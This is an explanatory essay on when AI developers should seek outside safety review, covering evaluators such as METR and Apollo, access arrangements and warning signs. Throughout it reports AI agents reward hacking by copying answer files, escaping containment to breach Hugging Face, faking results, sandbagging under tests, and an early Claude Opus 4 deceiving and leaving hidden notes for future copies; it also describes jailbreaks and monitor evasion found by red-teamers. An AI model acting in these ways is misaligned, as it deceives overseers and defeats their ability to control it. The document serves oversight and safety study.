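# When an AI Developer Should Consult Outside Safety Researchers

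## Who the outside researchers are and what they are asked to do

AI developers sometimes ask outside safety researchers to judge whether a system is dangerous. The practice is only a few years old. It ranges from a private conversation to researchers spending weeks in a company's offices, and the developer still mostly decides whether it happens.

Suppose a team has just trained an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself by writing code and running commands. The team expected it to finish about a third of a set of hard programming problems. It finished most of them, but on two it searched for the answer file and copied it. Someone asks whether they should show this to anyone outside, and the team lead wants to know who that would be and how much they would have to show.

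### Some terms

The team is a *developer*, meaning the company, group or person that trains an AI system or substantially modifies one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly the same definition for companies near the state of the art, counting anyone who trains a model from scratch or significantly extends an existing one, for instance by training it further or giving it tools. Developers therefore include a university group that retrains a downloadable model to find software flaws, but not a shop that puts someone else's chatbot on its website.

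*Catastrophic risk* is a chance of very large or irreversible harm, such as mass deaths or humans losing control of an AI system. An early worry among evaluators was that a model could earn money, buy computing power and spread copies of itself across the internet, because nobody could then simply switch it off.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The agent that copied the answer file is a mild case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes worse ones, citing a May 2026 report of 44 incidents in which agents at large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping test environments, faking results and hiding what they had done. Misalignment does not always create a catastrophic risk, since a weak system with unintended aims may do little damage.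 Catastrophic risk can also come from a perfectly obedient system if it helps somebody build a weapon.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, such as the longest programming job it can finish, or what it tends to do, such as how often it cheats. Researchers can infer little about a system's tendencies from a good score on a test of ability, and vice versa.

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. If the team lets its agent write code for the rest of the company next Monday, that is internal deployment, even though no customer has used the agent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed misalignment risks from agents deployed internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

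### The people outside

*Outside safety researchers* are people who study AI risks and are not employed by the developer. The most often mentioned group is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"), a US non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do without human help. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years at OpenAI. She told TIME that she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. She also said that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside. METR discloses in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies give it access to models and free usage.

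Other non-profits have narrower specialities. Redwood Research works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. Transluce studies how models behave and how to evaluate them, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research does similar work for developers and is best known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them.

Two governments have their own institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The institutes' access to models isn't guaranteed. *AI #190*, a post by the blogger thezvi, listed the UK institute regaining access among the news of one week in October 2026, which implies that it had lost access earlier.

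Academics bring knowledge of a particular field or of testing methods, and usually work with what is publicly available. Commercial assessors are the newest group. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to employees', according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

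There aren't enough outside safety researchers. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but a month later its chief executive still said it struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A large company can probably get METR's attention for a new flagship model. A university group with one surprising agent would do better to start with an academic who knows the relevant field.

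### What the developer shows, and what it gets back

*Consultation* here means any request by a developer for outside researchers' judgement on a project's safety. The forms below are ordered roughly by how much the developer reveals, starting with the least.

The team can ask an outsider a general question, such as "What would you test next if an agent started hunting for answer files?", without describing its own agent. The team reveals almost nothing about its work, and the outsider can say whether others have seen this behavior, which tests exist, and what people usually do about it. But the outsider can only answer the question as asked, and won't notice an alarming detail that the team left out. In a fuller version, the team asks the outsider to criticize the tests themselves. METR did this for OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, and published its recommendations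 along with OpenAI's response in October 2025.

**Review of a written risk argument.** The developer writes out its case that a system is safe enough, and outside researchers look for flaws. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. It gave reviewers the argument and some non-public material. METR (2026) replied that the evidence did not support the conclusion. The argument relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Such criticism is useful to a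 developer because an argument that reaches the right conclusion by luck may fail for the next model.

Reviewers can see more than the public does. Anthropic supplied an unredacted text of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, and METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions. But reviewers who work from documents still depend on what the developer chose to write down.

**Tests through a remote interface.** The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets outsiders send it tasks over the internet. For an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received:

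- the finished model and a "railfree" version, one without the usual restrictions
- the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software
- OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk

In return OpenAI got measurements and a judgement. The measurements were a mess, for an instructive reason. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The answer was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR regarded neither number as robust. Its judgement was firmer: drawing partly on other test scores that OpenAI shared, it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research, or that it had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own policy. (Such a level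 is a *capability threshold*, a degree of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards.)

Outside researchers can't answer every question with remote tests. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving in fairly obvious ways, which METR found reassuring. But if a later model is caught misbehaving less, it may be better behaved or just better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that telling these apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

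**Tests with access to the model's internals.** Researchers with this access can work with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network), look at what happens inside it as it runs, or train it further. Further training matters because a model may fail a dangerous task simply for lack of practice. In its early tests for self-replication, METR tried to give models every advantage, including good prompts, tools and extra training on the skills involved. If a model still makes no progress with this help, that is much better evidence that it lacks the ability. Looking inside may also help with models that recognise a test and change their behaviour, though this is more a hope than an established method. Few developers give this kind of access, which means handing over their most valuable property or at least letting researchers work with it under supervision. *Embedded Assessments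 for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluations had typically tested models through a remote interface.

In an **embedded assessment**, outsiders work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. The aim is *employee-level access*, comparable to that of the developer's own staff who do similar safety work. The outsiders examine more than the model. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to watch its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR and Redwood each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI for three weeks, and METR's *Updates* page reported in October 2026 that they too had found a number of new vulnerabilities. Chatting with a model from outside would not have revealed these flaws,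 because they were in the companies' own monitoring. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to host embedded assessments.

For the team with the surprising agent, a remote test might show that the agent can break out of a restricted environment. An embedded researcher can check whether the company's own environment would contain it, and whether anyone would read the alert.

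In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood for a planned two-day on-site visit to study how the agents had behaved. After the first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back for a second visit, and then for a third to fill gaps with a more complete set of transcripts. METR (2026) said these broader datasets greatly strengthened the report.

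The investigators still couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR had said in late July that a thorough investigation would require researchers to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. That could take weeks or months. Ideally, the developer would learn which part of training produced the behaviour and whether the planned fix would remove it.

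The ordering is only rough. A six-day incident inquiry can show outsiders less of a company's internal workings than a three-week embedded assessment does, but it belongs at the end because it exposes something the developer already knows went wrong.

### Advice, assurance and enforcement

When a company says that its model "had outside review", it could mean that outsiders advised the team, vouched for the model to the public, or had the power to stop it. People often confuse these roles, which need quite different arrangements.

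Advice is for the team, and the developer is free to ignore it. It can stay private, which may well improve it, because engineers talk more freely about a failure they don't yet understand if nobody is going to publish it. The holes METR found in Anthropic's monitoring were worth fixing whether or not anyone else heard of them. A team that has just watched its agent copy an answer file mostly needs advice, and a general question may be enough to start the conversation.

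Assurance is for people outside the company, such as customers, investors, lawmakers, and those who would bear the harm. It only works if they have reason to believe the reviewer, so the reviewer's independence and right to publish unfavorable findings both matter. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditors have to take on trust from the company. They put the best current practice at the lowest level. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet do.

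METR staff evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. For that reason, METR says, readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Developers can also withhold information from the public when a report is published. Anthropic redacted part of METR's long study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, removing the analysis of what might slow that down. thezvi complained about the redaction in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

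One engagement can serve both purposes if the terms allow it. METR advised Anthropic by criticising the automated-research section of its risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR also published its reviews of both the original and the revised text. If it had published only the second review, readers would not have learned that the original argument didn't hold up.

Outside researchers can't force a developer to act, as regulators, courts and the company's own board can. Brundage and colleagues say explicitly that auditing complements regulation and does not replace it. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to be able to take serious unresolved concerns to the board and eventually to a government body, but the evaluators themselves would still have no power of enforcement. Even the legal duty to hire an auditor that Illinois has introduced for large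 developers doesn't give the auditor a regulator's powers. If METR had judged GPT-5.6 Sol too dangerous to release, nothing in the arrangement METR describes would have stopped OpenAI from releasing it.

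## Signs that an AI project could be dangerous

Outside researchers usually see a project only if someone inside it thinks it is worth showing them, so the people who built it must do the first screening. An engineer can do most of this in a few days by answering six questions. What harmful tasks can the system do? What can it access? What behavior did its training reward? Have its abilities improved suddenly? Does it behave differently when it seems to recognize a test? Has a safeguard already failed?

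A model's abilities and access together limit how much harm it can do. A model that is good at hacking can't do much on a disconnected computer. If a model cheats in training or behaves differently when tested, the team can't trust its other measurements, and a jump in ability makes those measurements out of date. A failed safeguard means the team was wrong about something it was relying on.

### Dangerous abilities

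Most large developers publish a *safety framework*, a policy that sets out thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. Three abilities often appear in these frameworks: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research.

Tests for biological risk should measure how much further somebody gets with the model than without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for systems that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar level for novices and compares the model with the tools available in 2021. The baseline matters a great deal to a small team, because a chatbot built on a downloadable model may be a big help compared with the tools of 2021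 but no help compared with the downloadable model, which anybody can already get. A team that modifies an existing model should therefore test both versions to see what it has added.

The direct way to measure whether a model helps novices do dangerous biological work is a trial in which some novices use the model and others don't. Small teams can rarely run such a trial, but they can give the model expert-written questions and ask a biologist to read the answers. A high score doesn't prove much, since answering questions is not laboratory work, but a low score is reassuring if the team tried hard to get the model's best answers.

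Cyber ability is easier to measure. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and a program can check the result. Deciding what score is too high is harder. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or that automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that document, objects that the level is vague and that models could massively boost human attackers before the models automate anything. A team can check for such a boost by testing the model alone and then with a skilled person using it.

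For AI research, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking how much code agents write by themselves, how long a task they can finish, and how helpful technical staff find them. It also offers a thought experiment in which agents count as having automated most of a lab's research and engineering if losing them would reduce productivity more than laying off half the lab's software engineers and researchers. A team can discuss this in one meeting, but it will only get opinions. The amount of code is probably the weakest indicator, because agents can write a lot of easy code. Staff opinions can also be wrong, as METR pointed out when it criticised the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report.

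### Three companies' thresholds for AI research

AI research is the easiest risk to compare across companies because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define levels for it. Google's wording comes from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A safety case, in the last column, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The security levels follow a scale by the research institute RAND.

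| Company | Lower level | Higher level | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | None | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research | Log all critical development work and search the logs for problems; ambitious security research; published risk reports |
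| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | High: stricter security. Critical: halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google | AI has sped up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Security level 3, then 4; a safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use |

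The speeds in these thresholds differ more than the wording suggests. Anthropic's doubling means two years' worth of progress in one year. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better methods, they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate. OpenAI's "Critical" level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, and Google gives no number. If AI research tripled the speed of progress, that would probably meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's measure of speed.

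OpenAI calls its measure of speed a lagging indicator. The company could confirm that the level applied only after three months at five times the 2024 rate, by which time it would have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. The superhuman research agent is supposed to be the early warning, but OpenAI gives no score that would identify one. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. So at all three companies, an employee has to judge whether a threshold has been crossed.

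OpenAI may change this wording. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A small team can't use these thresholds as they stand, but the methods are more useful to it. A group of four has no staff of research scientists to replace, and one university project doesn't double anyone's AI progress.

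Google sets alert thresholds meant to go off before a model reaches the level that matters. If a model's test score can rise by ten points between rounds of testing, the team should act ten points below that level. OpenAI decides in advance what it will do at each level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A small project could write a modest version in half a page, with a score, an action, and the name of the person who has to take it.

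OpenAI also has five conditions for tracking an ability closely, which can help a team rule out lesser concerns. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, harm on a very large scale (thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), something new compared with existing tools, and damage that is immediate or irreversible. For example, a chatbot that is rude to customers doesn't meet the scale condition, so its developer doesn't need to consult a safety researcher about the rudeness.

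### Autonomy and reach

An AI system with moderate abilities can be dangerous if people give it enough access. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which applies when people rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, so that sabotage leading to a later catastrophe is plausible. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a model could affect how the company trains its successor. The same model could be well below the threshold at a company that uses it to summarise meetings.

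The engineer can start with a list of every tool the agent has and the worst thing a single use of each could do. Credentials need more care. The list should include the passwords and keys the agent could *find*, in configuration files or old chat messages, as well as those somebody gave it. Then the engineer should measure:

- the longest stretch the agent works without anybody looking
- whether a program running inside its restricted environment can reach the internet
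- the time between a stop command and the agent actually stopping

OpenAI has built a control that stops further model output in its research work within 35 seconds of a command, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A small team may discover that it can't stop its own model until a particular person returns from a break.

A team should test whether its agent can reach the internet, rather than rely on a diagram of the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries, and contact agents from which they should be isolated. A small team can spend an afternoon telling its own agent to try the same things. If the agent gets out, the isolation has a gap, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the isolation is secure, because the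 next version may be better at escaping and an agent may try harder when escaping helps it finish a task.

### Training that rewards results however obtained

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program only checks whether the final answer is right, copying the answer scores as high as working it out. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking. The agent that found the answer file in the earlier example may have learned this behaviour from hundreds of similar small successes.

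Cheating can distort other measurements enormously, as it did when METR tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could manage.

The most useful thing an engineer can do here is read a random hundred of the highest-scoring attempts and count how many passed in a way nobody would accept from a colleague. Finding none does not rule out cheating. If 3% of such attempts are cheats, a random hundred will contain none about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). In a training run with 100,000 successful attempts, a 3% rate would mean reinforcing cheating 3,000 times. The team can also plant an answer file that no honest solution needs and log every time the agent opens it.

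A model's chain of thought may help reveal cheating, since models sometimes write down that they are about to cheat. During training, OpenAI measures what it calls monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can spot bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability is fragile because if a team penalises a model for writing "I'll just copy the answer", the model may stop writing it but keep copying.

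### Unexplained jumps in ability

OpenAI's models scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and 76% in November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). OpenAI partly explained the jump by newer models' ability to work by themselves for longer, and it began planning as though each new model could reach its "High" cyber level. This is a sensible response to a jump even when the cause is known, because safeguards that worked for the 27% model may be inadequate for the next one.

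To be able to recognise a jump in a model's score, everyone on the team should write down, before training starts, the score they expect and the score that would surprise them. Otherwise people tend to decide afterwards that they expected the result.

Most surprising jumps in test scores have ordinary causes. The test problems may have been in the training data, the scoring program may have a bug, the new model may have had more time per problem, or it may be cheating. On small tests, the jump may also be due to chance. With 50 problems and a true success rate around one half, scores vary by about 14 points either way, so a rise from 40% to 50% may not reflect any improvement. If the team rules out all these causes, it should test abilities that it did *not* train, because a general improvement is more worrying than a narrow one.

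After each round of post-training (the later training that shapes a finished model), Google checks whether the new version has meaningful new capabilities or is materially better than the last one it fully assessed. This check takes less work than a full assessment, which Google repeats if the change could undermine the reasons for thinking the model acceptable.

Teams could also watch *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. OpenAI has proposed perplexity as one basis for shared limits on AI capability, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek site InfoCom. But the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories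 and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A team can still use it to compare its own runs on the same text, but it could miss the kind of jump the team most wants to catch, because a new training method could double a model's score on hard problems and barely change its perplexity.

### Different behaviour under test

OpenAI defines *sandbagging* as a model's ability and tendency to perform quite differently on safety or capability tests than under real conditions. Google has a level for models that are good enough at situational awareness (discovering and using details of their own setting) and stealth (getting around basic oversight) that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control.

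A team can check for this by running the same task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, with realistic file names and a plausible request. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 of 200 runs that look like tests and 14 of 200 that look like work, the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and the team should believe the higher figure. It is also worth searching the chain of thought for remarks such as "this is probably an evaluation", which takes little effort.

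A difference between the two versions is good evidence of a problem, but the model may behave the same in both because it recognised both as tests, or neither, so matching results are poor evidence of safety. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. To deal with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in ability tests, OpenAI either finds a way to draw out the model's real performance or assumes a cautious upper limit on its abilities. A small team can assume that its model is as capable as the best comparable model anyone has tested.

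### An incident or a failed safeguard

An incident shows that something has already gone wrong, while the signs above are only predictions about what might. It counts even if nobody was hurt, because the same flaw may still be there when a more capable system is running.

The engineer should record how long it took for an automatic alert to go off, for a person to look, and for the system to stop, as well as what the system could have reached in the meantime. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got onto the live internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up website addresses. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家 reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating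 its most capable models for 11 days.

It is more worrying when a company discovers an AI system's unwanted behaviour because of a high bill than when its monitoring team catches it quickly. The team should then search its older logs for the same behaviour, since the first incident anyone notices is often not the first to occur.

### How well builders judge their own work

In 2026 developers' own tests missed some serious problems. In a July cyber evaluation that ended with the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full ability to attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The test relied on those controls without checking their strength. OpenAI also admitted that it had never been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI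 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI later ran its new monitoring system on the recorded activity. Business Today reported that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it already understood, so the system may do less well on an unfamiliar one. But the result suggests that evidence of the escape was available before the breach and nobody was looking for it.

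In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening containment, among other safeguards. But its checks missed the DNS hole, which was still open in September. This time the network protection failed, but monitoring caught the result.

METR similarly found gaps in Anthropic's agent monitoring, though in that case there was no emergency. Charnock and colleagues see a pattern in incidents at both companies, in which agents got past weak monitoring and containment systems that no outsider had seriously examined.

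Developers did better at judging their models' abilities. On 6 August, after a few days of internal evaluations and with assessments from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The warning, one of the most serious of the year, came largely from OpenAI's own tests.

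These few cases come from two companies that publish more about their failures than most. Problems that developers found and fixed themselves are rarely reported, so nobody can calculate how often developers miss problems. Still, in these cases the developers seem to have been fairly good at measuring what their models could do and worse at finding holes in safeguards they had built themselves. Programmers are similarly poor testers of their own code because they try the things they designed it to handle.

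### Who knows best?

People were arguing about this well before there were AI agents that could escape containment. One view is that when a developer has to decide whether to release or scale up a risky system, most of the people deciding won't know enough about AI risk. On this view, they will want to launch, and clever people can always find reasons to do what they want, such as that their design is different from the ones people used to worry about or that they have added a safety measure of their own. Being very good at making AI systems capable also doesn't make someone good at making them safe, just as a good engine designer may not know about crash testing.

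One objection to consulting outsiders is that the builders know the system better. If the usual arguments for danger depend on features that a design lacks, it is unreasonable to insist that the design is dangerous anyway and then look for new arguments. An outsider who has never seen the project is at least as much of an amateur as its builders. Safety researchers also mostly talk to each other, so they can become overconfident together. Delay is not always safe either, because a careful team that waits too long may lose the lead that allowed it to be careful.

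The reply to this is that people proposed AI systems that would only answer questions, thinking these would be safe, and others later found ways they could be dangerous. This happened with several designs, so perhaps we should expect the next design to have unknown problems even if it has none of the known ones. That history is a fair reason to look harder but a weak reason to expect disaster, because ingenious people can think of a way for almost any design to fail on paper, and they don't report their unsuccessful attempts. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence for the same point, because real safeguards failed in ways their builders had not expected.

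Developers and outside researchers would disagree much less if they considered what each side can be expected to know. Developers know what their system is, how they trained it and how it has behaved recently, while outsiders who have examined many systems know how such systems tend to fail. Judging the claim "our design is different" requires both kinds of knowledge, so neither side can settle it alone.

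A team that believes "the usual worries don't apply to our agent" can replace that with claims somebody can test, such as "our agent can't reach the internet" or "it doesn't cheat when nobody is checking." If the team can't turn its reassurance into anything testable, it should ask for help. An outsider who is sure that a system is dangerous but can't name any result that would change their mind isn't much help.

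### Three projects

The following projects are invented, including all the numbers.

At a customer service firm, fifteen people retrain a downloadable model on an online furniture shop's old support conversations. Their chatbot can look up orders and grant refunds of up to $50. It has no internet access and can't run code.

Four university researchers try a new training method on a small open model, using ordinary programming exercises. They also test the model on 100 tasks that involve finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, which they never trained it to do. They expected the score to rise from 18% to perhaps 25%, but it rises to 61%. They plan to publish the method and the model's weights in six weeks.

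One of the largest AI developers wants to give its newest agent access to all its code, its internal chat, and the computers on which it trains its next model. The agent would work unsupervised for up to 12 hours at a time. A second model would read the agent's logs and alert a person if something looked wrong.

| Sign | Customer service firm | University group | Leading company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
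| Dangerous abilities | Those of the original model | Finds and exploits software flaws | Strong at programming and hacking |
| Reach | Order records and small refunds | None now; unlimited after release | Code, chat and training computers |
| Training reward | Imitating past staff replies | Passing automatic tests | Passing automatic tests |
| Jump in ability | No | Yes, and unexplained | Yes, but close to the forecast |
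| Behaviour under test | No difference in a short check | Not yet checked | Sometimes remarks that a task looks like a test |
| Failed safeguard | None | None | The monitor missed 2 of 10 planted violations |

Retraining may have weakened the model's refusals, so the firm should compare how the original and retrained versions respond to the same list of harmful requests. Even if the retrained version refuses fewer of them, the firm adds little to the danger, because anyone can download the original and retrain it too. The realistic problem is customers who talk the chatbot into refunds. At 1,000 conversations a day, the firm could lose at most $50,000 in a day, and a daily cap on refunds would fix that. The firm doesn't need a safety researcher, but it should repeat the screening if somebody proposes letting the chatbot browse the web or log in as a member of staff.

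The university group should first do about two days of routine checks. It should repeat the training from a different random starting point, search the training data for the test problems, give the original model the same time per problem, and read a few dozen of the successful attempts. The margin of error on 61 out of 100 is about ten points, so chance can't explain the result.

If the jump survives, the main danger is probably the group's method rather than the small model itself. The method greatly improves hacking ability as a side effect, and once it is published, people with much larger models can use it and nobody can withdraw it. The group should therefore talk to an outsider before publication, and it can begin by describing the jump without explaining the method.

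The leading company's agent nearly fits Anthropic's description of a misaligned system in a high-stakes setting, except that nobody knows whether it is misaligned. The remarks about tests make its good behaviour in evaluations weaker evidence that it is safe. The monitoring result is also less reassuring than it looks, because two misses out of ten are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 3% to more than half. The people who planted the violations also built the monitor, so they probably planted the kinds they had already thought of.

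Someone has to attack the monitor and the permissions from inside, using ideas the company's own staff haven't had, and check whether a person responds to the alerts. More conversations with the model won't show whether these safeguards work. The company should bring in outside researchers before it gives the agent access to the training computers. Until then, it can let the agent read the code but keep it off those computers, which will slow the work somewhat.

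## What outside reviewers have found

Outside reviewers have mostly found weaknesses in safeguards, and developers have usually fixed them. It is much harder to find a case where a company cancelled or delayed a model because of what outsiders told it. The main published cases date from 2025 and 2026, and they differ greatly in how much the reviewers could see.

### Holes in safeguards

The clearest example of an outsider finding something a developer had missed is METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026. David Rein, who ran the test, had access that METR (2026) described as substantial, and Anthropic's staff answered his questions throughout. METR later disclosed that an Anthropic employee had started the collaboration. Rein wrote Anthropic a 26-page report on the vulnerabilities he found, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Only some of his METR colleagues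 saw even a redacted version of the report.

None of the flaws Rein found seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. But one person needed only about fifteen working days to find problems that the people running the system had missed, which is a small amount of work for a large company. He also left records of agents carrying out covert attacks and a small test of attack ideas. These may be more useful than the patches, because Anthropic can use them again on its next monitor.

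Government institutes have also found flaws in products' safeguards. In July 2025 the US institute, CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take over the computer session and impersonate the user on any site where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI started with early access and went on to attack the released product, so early access does not guarantee that outsiders will find a flaw before customers are exposed to it.

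The UK AI Security Institute began trying to bypass OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of those safeguards, models that would not refuse harmful requests, and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its rules, and further trained the classifiers that spot and block dangerous requests.

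Anthropic made a bigger change. It said in September 2025 that the two institutes had found a universal jailbreak, a way past its safeguards that worked for many different harmful questions. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address that whole class of attack instead of patching the one example. These accounts come from the companies, which had reason to present the institutes' work as a success, so it is hard to judge how serious the flaws were. It is easier to believe that they existed, since companies don't usually invent flaws in their own products.

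Outside reviewers may do well at testing safeguards partly because a flaw in a safeguard is easy to prove. A tester who gets past a monitor can show the developer the log, which leaves little to dispute. But whether a model is too dangerous to release is a matter of judgement, and a company that disagrees with the reviewers can release it anyway.

### Weak tests and arguments

Developers sometimes ask outsiders to check their evidence instead of their systems. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released the downloadable model gpt-oss. Attackers would be able to retrain the model, so OpenAI first trained it on biology and hacking to try to make it as dangerous as possible, then measured what it could do. Such a test can make a model look safer than it is if the developer doesn't try hard enough to make it dangerous.

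OpenAI asked the reviewers to criticise its method because repeating the training would have been expensive. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, an older OpenAI model that had been through the same treatment. They then questioned OpenAI's researchers in a meeting. The process took several weeks, and METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says the reviewers' feedback led it to change the final training procedure. In its description of the model, OpenAI listed which recommendations it had adopted and which it had not.

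METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights, an irreversible step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had postponed the release in July 2025 to allow more safety tests. The reviewers may have influenced that decision, but OpenAI credits them only with improving the method.

METR also reviewed the evidence in Anthropic's sabotage risk report twice. The first review covered the version of 11 February 2026, and the second covered a revision that METR received on 3 March. METR said it expected the public version to match the revision in content, and promised a further review if Anthropic made other changes that affected its opinions. It also published an appendix on how its two reviews differed. Readers can use these documents to check whether Anthropic changed its argument during the reviews.

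The sabotage report described many of the monitoring systems that Rein attacked in the same month. Someone who only read the report could have checked whether its argument made sense, but would have had little chance of discovering the vulnerabilities he found.

### Misbehaving models

In spring 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming, which means pursuing an aim while hiding it from the people in charge. Apollo put the model in situations where deception would help it reach a goal, and found that it deceived more often than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, either inside the company or outside, and Anthropic published that advice.

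Anthropic published the advice in May 2025 in the system card, the report of test results released with the model. According to the card, Apollo saw the model try to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. The attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

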